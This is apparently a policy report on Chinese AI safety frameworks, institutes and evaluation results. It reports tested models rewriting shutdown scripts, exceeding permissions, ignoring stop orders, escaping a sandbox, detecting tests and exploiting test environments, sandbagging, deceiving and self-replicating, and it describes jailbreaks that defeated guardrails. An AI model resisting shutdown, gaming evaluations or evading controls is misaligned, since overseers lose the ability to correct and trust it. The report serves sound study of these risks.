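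A safeguard against prompt injection works much the same way whether the attacker wants a banned pamphlet or instructions for a weapon. Chinese and foreign engineers could therefore compare how well their safeguards resist attack without agreeing on what a model should refuse. Sharing test questions would be harder, because a Chinese question bank would mix questions about banned material with questions about weapons.

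TC260 also lists the risk that China will lose access to foreign technology. It accuses unnamed countries of using technological monopoly, export controls and other "unilateral coercive measures" to cut the global AI supply chain, which threatens supplies of chips, software, tools and services. The United States, which restricts exports of advanced chips to China, is the obvious target. Unlike the other inherent risks, this one comes from foreign governments' policies rather than from a weakness in the technology.

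No American government would accept that its export controls are an AI safety risk as serious as a model that resists shutdown. The two issues are easy to separate in principle, because TC260's account of deceptive models does not depend on its complaint about chips. But Chinese negotiators might link them, and they could cite the framework as an official text that does so.

The lists do not show which risks matter most to the government. Framework 2.0 covered nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer expected political content to stay at the top even as officials paid more attention to weapons and loss of control. They judged that Beijing still gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its dangers, in both words and practice. Framework 3.0 has not changed that balance. Its principles call innovation the "first priority" and promise tolerance for new technology, along with regulatory sandboxes,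 which let companies try out new products under supervision and correct mistakes.

The principles also commit officials to act promptly on risks to national security, the public interest, people's legal rights and "human survival and development".

### What the framework cannot do

Framework 3.0 cannot fine a company, suspend its service or stop it from releasing a model. Wen Yuheng, the law scholar who compared it to a measuring stick for regulators, argues in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that companies also have a commercial reason to follow its recommendations, since doing so would help them win users' trust. That may persuade a company to protect its customers' data, but it is less likely to persuade one to pay for tests of whether a model would resist shutdown, because few customers would notice them.

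Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV News that China urgently needs routine specialist tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and weak safeguards in models. Companies already test their chatbots' answers before release, so his remark suggests the CAC knows that those tests reveal little about security.

Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped prepare 3.0, described the system that officials want. Companies would assess themselves, outside bodies would check the results, and regulators would review some of those results and carry out spot checks. The tests would change as the technology did. Such a system could deal with dangerous capabilities, but a regulator would still have to decide which capabilities to test and what should happen after a bad result.

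### Laws, plans and a white paper

Chinese texts with more legal or political authority contain less about frontier AI. The amended Cybersecurity Law is the clearest example. Its AI clause commits the state to both development and safety, but the newsletter AI Safety in China found that it creates no new duties for developers and addresses no specific dangers, not even the use of AI in cyberattacks. The newsletter calls the clause mainly a policy signal. It still helps officials who want to write an AI rule, because they can now cite a national law that mentions AI.

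China's national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, also lists AI safety among the risks officials should prepare for. That September, a week after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 published guidelines on how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents. An incident's grade determines how quickly a company should act and whom it should notify. But the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks, so they might be much less useful if a model had copied itself to servers abroad than after a data leak.

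China's arms-control white paper of November 2025 states government policy but does not directly bind companies. It warns about combining AI with dual-use chemicals. AI Safety in China noted that it does not cover other ways AI could help people make CBRN weapons, nor does it cover AI-enabled cyberattacks. Framework 2.0, published two months earlier, had covered nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. So TC260's experts had a wider view of the danger than the diplomats and military officials who handle arms control, or at least were freer to publish it.

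Work on practical tests has also focused on everyday harms. In July 2026, Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes it as a response to concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

Neither the Cybersecurity Law nor the emergency guidelines specifically require Chinese developers to prevent a model from escaping control or helping to make a weapon. This does not prove that officials take catastrophic risk lightly. Governments often discuss new dangers in expert guidance before they legislate, and requirements about hallucinations are easier to write than requirements about AI that deceives its testers.

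### Xi's speech and the regulator's warning

China's leaders had warned about AI in general terms before 2026. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's top seven leaders and its senior official for science, described unchecked international competition in AI as a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. He rejected the idea that safety holds back development. AI Safety in China reports that he compared AI to a car on a motorway, whose driver needs working brakes before accelerating.

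Xi gave the subject much more prominence in July 2026, when he attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He called for AI to stay under human control and asked officials to pay close attention to its "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks. TC260 already used those two categories. According to Wen, Framework 1.0 focused on inherent risks and risks in use, and 2.0 added derivative risks. The committee's technical vocabulary had therefore probably reached the leadership before Xi's own sentence about laws, monitoring and emergency response went into Framework 3.0.

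The speech leaves open how far China will go. On the ChinaTalk podcast *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recorded around the May summit, a guest said that before Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared in April, Chinese leaders had opened AI safety for discussion but had not made up their minds about it. Xi has since publicly committed to the goal of human control, but not to a particular way of achieving it.

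In early September the CAC itself warned about loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. Concordia AI led its 10 September newsletter with the warning, under the headline "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". Neither risk has much to do with political speech, and neither is among the 31 risks in the standard that the regulator uses to test chatbots. The warning does not oblige companies to do anything, but the CAC, unlike TC260, can turn its concerns into rules.

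Framework 3.0 appeared on 14 September, within a week of that newsletter. On the same day, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had written about the grave dangers of AI and described its development as a race between democracies and authoritarian states. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) calls the response a sharp rebuke. The ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026).

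The two statements are compatible. TC260 warned about some of the same dangers as Amodei, but it had not proposed the slowdown that the ministry was rejecting. In its principles, TC260 asks for shared norms on catastrophic risk while companies keep innovating. Any Chinese official would also have found Amodei's description of the race hard to accept, whatever they thought about the risks. China's position in September was therefore closer to Ding's than to Amodei's, since China wanted stronger safeguards but not slower development.

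That position leaves much more room for a red line on what AI systems may do than for a general limit on how capable they may become. Sheehan and Singer thought Framework 2.0 was mainly for Chinese regulators and companies and did not lay the groundwork for any specific international agreement. Framework 3.0 still has that domestic purpose, but its principles now also call for research on common norms for catastrophic risk and for a widely accepted global framework soon, with the new World AI Cooperation Organization as one place to work on it.

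### Plans for binding rules

Some of these concerns may soon appear in more binding texts. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research on broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. In early November, officials described plans for safety standards that would cover AI systems from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports including one from Bloomberg, relays a description of the plans as among the most comprehensive efforts to deal with AI that escapes human control. The planned legislation would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI.

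Standards for development could also cover models that the public cannot use, which the current chatbot rules do not cover. The reports give no timetable and do not specify whether the standards would require tests for deception, resistance to shutdown or help with weapons. TC260 dropped its earlier warning about long-term risks when it turned its chatbot requirements into a national standard, so the drafts will be a more reliable guide to the final requirements than the announcement.

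## What can China's AI safety institutes do?

If China does start to require tests for deception or for help with weapons, it will need organisations to run them. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has mostly organised meetings with foreign experts since its launch in February 2025, although its name suggests it would be the obvious candidate. Its member institutes and a few related bodies do the technical work. There is no public evidence that any of these organisations can make a company hand over a model before release.

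### How CnAISDA came about

The template for CnAISDA came from abroad. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that study the dangers of advanced AI and test models for them. China attended and signed the summit's declaration. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to trace what followed in China. In June 2024, several Chinese panellists at a conference in Beijing welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. A month later, the Party leadership set the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", without specifying which risks it should cover. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then founded their own institutes, and websites appeared claiming to represent a national one.

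Four people did most to promote the idea. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, became the association's public champion. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises China's cabinet on policy. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had warned the UN Security Council about extinction. In September 2024 he showed a UN audience a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. Fu, Yao and Xue all work at Tsinghua University, and the association uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number.

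CnAISDA has eight members: Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two bodies under the industry ministry, the think tank CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The center has little background in AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support or to speak for industry. By building a network, the government avoided choosing among the rival groups.

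China's exclusion from an international network of AI safety institutes was probably a major reason for the launch in Paris. The United States hosted the network's first meeting in November 2024. China was not among the ten founding members, although some Chinese experts attended part of the meeting. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) gives three explanations that observers discussed in private. Chinese officials may have moved too slowly, the organisers may have preferred like-minded partners, or Beijing may have feared announcing an institute and then not being invited. Nobody has confirmed any of these explanations.

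The AI Action Summit in Paris was the next large gathering of governments on the subject. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led the Chinese delegation as Xi's special envoy, but the delegation kept a low profile. CnAISDA appeared at an official side event, where its organisers could introduce it to foreign institutes as their Chinese counterpart. CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order, which suggests the founders had two audiences in mind. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions.

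### CnAISDA and its British counterpart

| | UK AI Security Institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 full-time (2025) | None of its own in October 2025; no later figure is public |
| Budget | £50 million a year (2025) | None of its own in October 2025; no later figure is public |
| Legal status | Government body | Network of existing institutions with government support; its legal form is not public |
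| Access to models before release | Yes, for some frontier models | No public sign of any |
| Published tests | Several, including a December 2025 report covering more than 30 frontier systems | None known under its own name; some members publish results |

The gap in the first two rows is slightly smaller than it looks, because CnAISDA's members have their own staff and money. The third row is the hardest to interpret. Fu wrote that the association had government support, and AI Frontiers reports that an official from the NDRC, the planning ministry, publicly confirmed this. This shows that the state approves of CnAISDA, but not which ministry, if any, gives it instructions.

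Since its launch, CnAISDA has mostly held events. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it hosted panels on topics such as technical verification and the risks of AI agents, and reissued a set of voluntary company commitments. A year later it organised a closed-door evening session at the same conference. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that more than 70 people attended, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Speakers presented work on safety benchmarks and on a scale for rating the maturity of developers' safety practices. Participants also discussed what role AI safety institutes should have, so CnAISDA's own role may not be settled.

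The British institute has tested at least one Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which got past its sandbox. CnAISDA has no comparable public result for any model.

### Who does the testing

Of CnAISDA's members, CAICT has published the most revealing test results about Chinese models. In November 2025 it reported on 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. According to a summary in AI Safety in China, CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced prompts to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. These tests cover the kind of catastrophic risk that matters for red lines, since a model that writes malware for amateurs is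 dangerous regardless of the political views it expresses.

In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which adds a category for frontier risks, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But its published results cover much less than the benchmark does. AI Safety in China found that the 2025 results covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices, and the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark. CAICT also usually leaves out the models' names, so customers and foreign governments cannot tell which ones did badly.

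The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is a municipal body launched in September 2024 and led by Zeng Yi. It is not one of CnAISDA's eight members, although Zeng's employer, the Institute of Automation, is. Beijing-AISI runs ForesightSafety Bench, which tests models in simulated operating systems, databases and other environments where they can use tools. In these tests, some models exceeded their permissions or did not stop when a human told them to. Beijing-AISI also produced a tool for auditing the security of OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly in China in early 2026.

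Shanghai AI Lab probably has the strongest technical team. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that the lab understands how to evaluate frontier models because it trains large models itself. It maintains OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of benchmarks, and has proposed its own danger thresholds. In Triolo's view, the lab builds the testing tools, while Tsinghua and Beijing-AISI work out which risks to test for and why.

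The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs WG9, the working group on AI *anquan* that TC260 announced on 20 March 2026. Previously, the TC260 group responsible for AI also covered subjects such as quantum computing. WG9's vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state centre for evaluating information security. At WG9's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called on members to anticipate frontier risks and to explore mutual recognition of test results between countries.

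Mutual recognition means that a regulator in one country accepts a test done in another without repeating it. A developer could then show a Chinese test result to regulators in London, or a British one to regulators in Beijing. This would work only if both sides ran much the same test and trusted each other's laboratories. CAICT has pointed out that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar methods but cover different subjects, with foreign testers focusing on frontier risks and Chinese testers on compliance with domestic laws and values. A test of whether a model writes working malware would be a more promising start than a general safety score, because a Chinese score might partly depend on how the model answers political questions.

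### How the institutes rank catastrophic risk

The experts who built CnAISDA rank loss of control among their top concerns. Xue Lan told the newsletter Pekingnology that it was the most concerning of three types of risk, ahead of misuse and AI's wider effects on society, and that it had already begun to emerge. At the Shanghai session in July, Yao listed loss of control over long tasks as one of three major risks, alongside misuse and "cognitive erosion".

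CAICT, a state-affiliated think tank in the same association, disagrees. Its November 2025 report gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, based on the severity and likelihood of the harm and the maturity of the technology. Chatbot data leaks in some industries were a medium priority because they are fairly mild but common. Loss of control ranked lower because CAICT thought it unlikely soon, though extremely severe. The report still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It does not discuss CBRN weapons, which AI Safety in China found surprising because CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance.

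This kind of ranking is a reasonable way to decide what inspectors should do this year. It works less well for irreversible harms, because a low probability can push them down the list until it is too late to prepare. It is also sensitive to new evidence. CAICT published the ranking eight months before the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents, and by its own method such an incident should raise the likelihood score.

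The World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, has published two expert reports on the same problem. The 2025 report (Zeng, Wang et al.), led by Zeng Yi and the University of Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, proposes a global system centred on the UN, with emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. The report discusses risks to human survival, but official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions that year barely mentioned AI.

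The second report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), came out in November. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led it with Qiao Qian of Renmin University, and the writing group came mainly from Renmin, Beijing-AISI, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference's staff. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, CAICT and a few foreign organisations such as SaferAI. According to a note, its conclusions do not represent the position of any institution or country. The report excludes military AI.

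They identify misuse and crime, the integrity of information, and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns, because these already cause harm. They place catastrophic and existential risks last of the five groups. They think the conditions that might trigger these risks are still poorly understood, and ask for "forward-looking assessment".

This sounds similar to CAICT's ranking, but the paper assesses urgency and potential consequences separately instead of combining them into one priority. Where a harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the means to shut a system down. It goes further than TC260 on superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds the best human performance across important fields, by recommending caution even in research and development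 until there is adequate evidence that people can control it.

The report also assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Researchers looked in public documents for 130 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a country has a channel for reporting AI incidents. They grouped these under 22 indicators and gave each country one of five grades on each. About two-thirds of the countries had "relatively stable arrangements" for setting standards. Only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and about a fifth for controlling how AI is deployed. Fewer than 30% had them for sharing information about risks across borders and holding joint exercises.

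China is one of the 24 countries. The study charts their grades on each indicator but does not combine them into an overall score or ranking. Its method is better at showing whether rules exist than how good they are. For example, one of the 130 facts it checks is whether a country has arrangements for a safety assessment before deployment. China's chatbot tests would presumably count, even though companies don't have to include any questions about weapons or loss of control. A "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so secretive governments may look less prepared than they are.

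### A diplomatic front or the start of a domestic capacity

One reading is that CnAISDA exists to give China a seat at foreign meetings. Its lack of staff, its calendar of events and its website, which in 2025 existed only in English, support that view. So does the attitude of the authorities. Alvin Graylin, another contributor to the collection by Graylin and colleagues, heard from contacts close to the regulators that "safety" still mainly meant security and control of information, and that company labs treated it as a matter of compliance. In September 2026, two years after the Party set a similar goal, the Minister of State Security was still calling for the "swift establishment" of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily. He evidently did not think CnAISDA had met that goal.

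The association is limited even as a diplomatic channel. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfer. Ordinary conversation is still legal, but AI Frontiers expects the listing to discourage technical exchanges.

Triolo makes the best case for the other reading. Beijing often governs strategic technologies, such as semiconductors, through overlapping institutions, so he thinks foreigners were wrong to keep looking for a single Chinese safety institute. For example, CnAISDA's website lists WG9's chair and its CAICT vice-chair, Wei Kai, among its leading figures, so some of the people who represent China abroad also draft domestic standards.

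The evidence so far supports the first reading for the association and the second for its members. CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab have become better at testing, but they would probably have done so without CnAISDA, and no evidence shows that it directs or funds their work. Calling the association a "front" is a little unfair if that implies pretence, since Yao and Zeng were warning about extinction before it existed.

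The members lack authority. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab can demand an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve one. Companies also have a good reason to refuse, because the lab builds competing models. The CAC has power over releases, but its tests mostly cover content. WG9 is the most likely place to combine the members' safety work with the CAC's authority, since the CAC already uses TC260's standards when it tests companies' models. The group's published priorities for 2026 include agent safety, guardrails and a way to grade the security risks of AI applications, but they do not specifically mention weapons or loss of control.

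## Where do Chinese researchers set danger thresholds, and what have their tests found?

In 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, now in version 2.0, which sets the kind of thresholds that WG9's published priorities leave out. The framework is separate from TC260's similarly named guidance and has no official force. But the laboratory's director chairs WG9, so these thresholds would be an obvious starting point if TC260 ever wrote a standard for dangerous capabilities.

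The laboratory tested 18 models against the first version in 2025. None crossed a red line, but most had passed the early-warning line for at least one risk. Models have become much stronger since then. In November 2026, Concordia AI reported that a new DeepSeek model, tested without external safeguards, rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases.

### From a threat scenario to a red line

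AI45Lab, the laboratory's site for its safety publications, lists the framework's six stages as identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. A developer works out what could go wrong, decides in advance how much risk is too much, tests the model, compares the results with the thresholds, reduces the risk and makes someone responsible for managing it. The four categories of risk are misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks. Systemic risks include collusion, in which several AI agents cooperate in an activity such as fraud.

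To set the thresholds, researchers split each threat into three parts. The deployment environment is where the model runs, what it can reach and who oversees it. The threat source is whoever or whatever would cause the harm. The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen. Shanghai AI Lab shortens the three to "E-T-C" and applies the method to real models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

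The researchers then look for combinations of the three that could end in disaster. The unacceptable outcome is the red line, and a concrete scenario that could contribute to it is a yellow line. A model that has crossed neither line is in the green zone, so its developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. If a model is in the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who can use it. If it is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk has been reduced enough.

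That last condition makes the framework's red lines less strict than international ones would probably be. They set out when a developer should stop and what it should do before starting again, whereas states that agreed on a red line would be promising never to cross it.

The framework is based on a principle that the laboratory's researchers call the "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety should improve at the same rate as capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, a developer that improved both equally would move along a 45-degree line, while one that improved only capability would fall below it. The principle allows fast development as long as safety keeps up, so it fits the Chinese government's position fairly well. Despite its name, it is a guide and not a scientific law. Capability and safety have no common unit, so a tester cannot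 use the 45-degree line to decide where to put a yellow line for, say, biological weapons.

### A cyberattack, from scenario to verdict

In a simplified example of the method, the outcome to prevent is an attack that shuts down a city's hospitals. The threat source is a criminal gang, and the deployment environment is an agent with internet access and ordinary hacking tools. The gang's plan depends on one enabling capability, the agent's ability to find a weakness in a hospital's network and turn it into working attack code with little human help. The shutdown would be the red line, and an agent that made this scenario realistic would cross a yellow line.

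The laboratory could not test that on a real hospital, so it used two substitutes. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. In the autonomous attack test, it has to analyse a vulnerability and produce a working exploit, doing the planning and coding itself.

None of the 18 models crossed the yellow line for cyber offence in July 2025. Shanghai AI Lab also found that safety scores on cyber offence had gradually declined in newly released models.

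The verdict would have been less comforting if the laboratory had tested a different scenario. In CAICT's tests four months later, amateurs got working attack code from Chinese coding models in about a third of attempts. The two organisations tested different models, and CAICT measured how much a model helps an amateur, while the laboratory's autonomous attack test measured how far a model can get by itself. A model could therefore easily pass one test and fail the other.

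The same ambiguity appears in the most recent Chinese test of a major model, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The model can help users find and exploit vulnerabilities, but it cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Whether that crosses a yellow line depends on how skilled the attacker already is. If an agreement banned "dangerous cyber capability" without describing the attacker, it would be unclear whether the ban covered this model.

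### The verdicts in the other areas

The 18 models tested in 2025 came from American, Chinese and French developers. Eight were Chinese (from DeepSeek and Alibaba), and 13 of the 18 were open-weight. The laboratory did not test any of its own models.

| Risk area | What the 2025 tests measured | Result for the 18 models | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers; writing a working exploit | All below the yellow line | More complex scenarios |
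| Biological and chemical | Correcting laboratory procedures; hazardous knowledge and refusals | Yellow zone not ruled out for most | Not covered |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most in the yellow zone | Tests whether newer models can persuade other models |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately underperforming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Covered |
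| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow the set goal while pursuing another | All below the yellow line | Agents that change as they add memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Setting up a full working copy on other machines | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Covered |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned | Not covered |

The yellow results on deception and self-replication came from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These models are often better at long tasks. On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 50.3, while its standard model V3 scored 20.0. OpenAI's o4-mini, also a reasoning model, scored highest at 61.2, but Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32b scored only 8.5.

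The biological and chemical result is the least satisfactory because it is inconclusive. Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and wanted more detailed threat modelling before claiming more. In one test, models had to find the error in a laboratory procedure. A model that does this well helps a student fix a failing experiment, but it could also help someone trying to grow a pathogen. The test shows that the model has the knowledge, but not whether an untrained person could use it successfully in a real laboratory.

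Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, also affects the other rows, because a green result for cyber offence may reflect sandbagging rather than a lack of capability. Collusion has no zone because it depends on how several agents interact, while the laboratory's method compares risk with a single model's capabilities.

The most recent edition, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five of the seven areas. For uncontrolled AI research, the laboratory studied "mis-evolution", in which agents change for the worse as they expand their own memory and tools. This is a problem for any rule that relies on testing before release, since an agent that passed may behave differently a month later. The laboratory also tested ways to reduce the risks. The report does not cover biological and chemical weapons, the area with the vaguest result in 2025.

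### What Concordia AI's monitoring shows

Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to track the risks of AI models over time. The platform covers 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It started with cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. For each area, Concordia AI runs a set of benchmarks and combines the results into a Risk Index.

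The index depends on both a model's capabilities and how well its safeguards work. A model with extensive knowledge of toxins that reliably refuses requests for help with poisoning can therefore have a lower index than a weaker model that complies. This makes the index more useful than a capability score for judging a release, but changes in it are harder to interpret because a rise can come from better capabilities, worse safeguards or both.

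The platform's first results, which Concordia AI published in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, showed that risks had risen sharply over the previous year in all four areas. According to AI Safety in China, the report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse had improved, while safety related to loss of control had stagnated.

A likely reason is that developers can make a model refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples of them and filtering its inputs. They have no equally simple way to stop a model from deceiving its testers or resisting an order, because it can do either without a user asking for anything forbidden.

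On 19 July 2026 Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform. In August AI Safety in China reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A rise is consistent with how quickly models improved in 2026, but its size is harder to judge because the platform had just changed and new tests could account for some of the increase. A higher index also does not mean that a disaster has become proportionally more likely.

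### A closer look at one DeepSeek model

The assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 is more detailed. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for it, but agreed the fee in advance and had no power to change or veto the findings. Concordia AI tested the model through its public interface, with and without additional guardrails outside the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. It compared the model with its previous version, two other Chinese models (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

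DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best open-weight and proprietary models in all five areas tested, which were the platform's original four plus harmful manipulation. Concordia AI cautions that this does not necessarily make it safer to deploy. The model still beat human baselines on some biological benchmarks, and it may help non-specialists fix failed laboratory work or interpret DNA sequences. Its attempts at manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's, but it was more willing than the other models to try persuading people on harmful topics.

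The shutdown result is the most relevant to loss of control. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. But it had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long, so it would probably have struggled to escape.

That combination is tolerable under the framework's outcome-based red lines because no catastrophe follows from it. A red line on behaviour, such as a ban on AI systems that disable their own shutdown, would count both 12% and 40% as failures.

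Neither figure is reliable, however. Concordia AI found that the model often recognised the shutdown test as a test. This may have led it to behave better because it was being observed, or worse because it treated the exercise as a game. It also sometimes searched for the answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem.

The guardrails could not stop a determined attacker either. When Concordia AI used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The guardrails recovered 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the area, with the largest gain in biology. A company that offers the model through its website can keep the guardrails in place, but anyone who downloads the model can leave them out.

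### Lower thresholds for open-weight models

For models in the yellow zone, the framework's main recommendation is controlled deployment, which is impossible once the weights are public. In 2025 most of the 18 models were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Only five of the 18 were proprietary, so several of the yellow ones must have been open-weight models whose deployment their developers could no longer control.

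*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that a capability test should trigger action earlier when the developer plans to release the model's weights. It keeps the red and yellow lines of version 2.0, which cover cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Tse, Galeev and colleagues work at Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops the GLM models and has a commercial interest in open release.

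For example, suppose a model can guide a beginner through part of a dangerous chemical procedure. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can monitor requests, block suspicious users and withdraw the model. If it has published the weights, it can do none of these things, so the same test score means a greater chance of harm. Tse and colleagues add a fourth part to the analysis, societal resilience, or how well society can withstand the harm. A model that finds software flaws is less of a threat where companies install security updates promptly.

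They also acknowledge that open-weight models help defenders, who can run them on their own computers to investigate an attack, and researchers, who can examine them in ways that a company's online service does not allow. They add that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power that the risk of deliberate misuse comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

Tse and colleagues are less convincing when they leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse. They found no substantial evidence for including it and promise to add it if such evidence appears. The DeepSeek assessment, which Concordia AI published the same month, arguably provides some. If guardrails cut shutdown resistance from 40% to 12%, a downloaded copy without them is more likely to resist shutdown than the version on a guarded service. The model's awareness that it was in a test weakens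 this evidence, but the gap is large enough to be worth re-examining.

### The Fudan study of self-replication

Before the laboratory published any thresholds, Chinese researchers had announced that AI had crossed a red line. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could copy themselves. In Beijing that March, scientists from China and the West had named self-replication as a red line.

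The Fudan team gave each model software that let it run commands and plan several steps ahead, then told it to make a separate, working copy of itself. Both models succeeded in many of their attempts. They also dealt with obstacles, such as missing software, without human help.

The researchers told the models to replicate, so the study tested ability and does not show that a model would try to copy itself unprompted. The models' files were within easy reach, so the task only required copying files and starting a program, which is routine work for a software engineer. An escaping model would also have to obtain its own files, find and pay for another computer, and keep its copy running while people tried to remove it.

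Later tests included more of those steps. In the Shanghai laboratory's 2025 test, models had to set up copies of themselves on other machines without supervision, and most stayed in the green zone. RepliBench, a benchmark from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), breaks self-replication into separate skills. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did well at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and keep access to them. Several of these skills were improving, but only in simplified environments.

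DeepSeek V4 Pro's limited ability to replicate in 2026 is consistent with this, but the model was behind the frontier, so its result is weak evidence about the strongest models. The Fudan study's warning was early and overstated. The study is still useful for drafting red lines, because a ban on any model that "can copy itself" would have covered two models that were already free to download in 2024. A ban on copying without permission would not have applied, since the researchers had asked the models to copy themselves.

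### Where Western thresholds would give a different answer

Outside China, companies set the best-known thresholds. METR, an American evaluation group, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, most of them American and none Chinese. The basic method is similar to Shanghai's. A company names a dangerous capability, tests for it and promises stronger safeguards if a model has it.

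Many of the companies' thresholds are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because terms such as "severe" had no measurable conditions attached. The Shanghai laboratory's terms "intolerable" and "manageable" are similarly vague where they aren't tied to a test result. The review also found that the companies' plans for loss of control mostly described open research problems.

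The verdicts would differ most on persuasion. A yellow result in Shanghai calls for stronger safeguards, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its main safety framework in April 2025 and handles it through other policies. The same finding about GPT-4o would therefore have required no action under that framework. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

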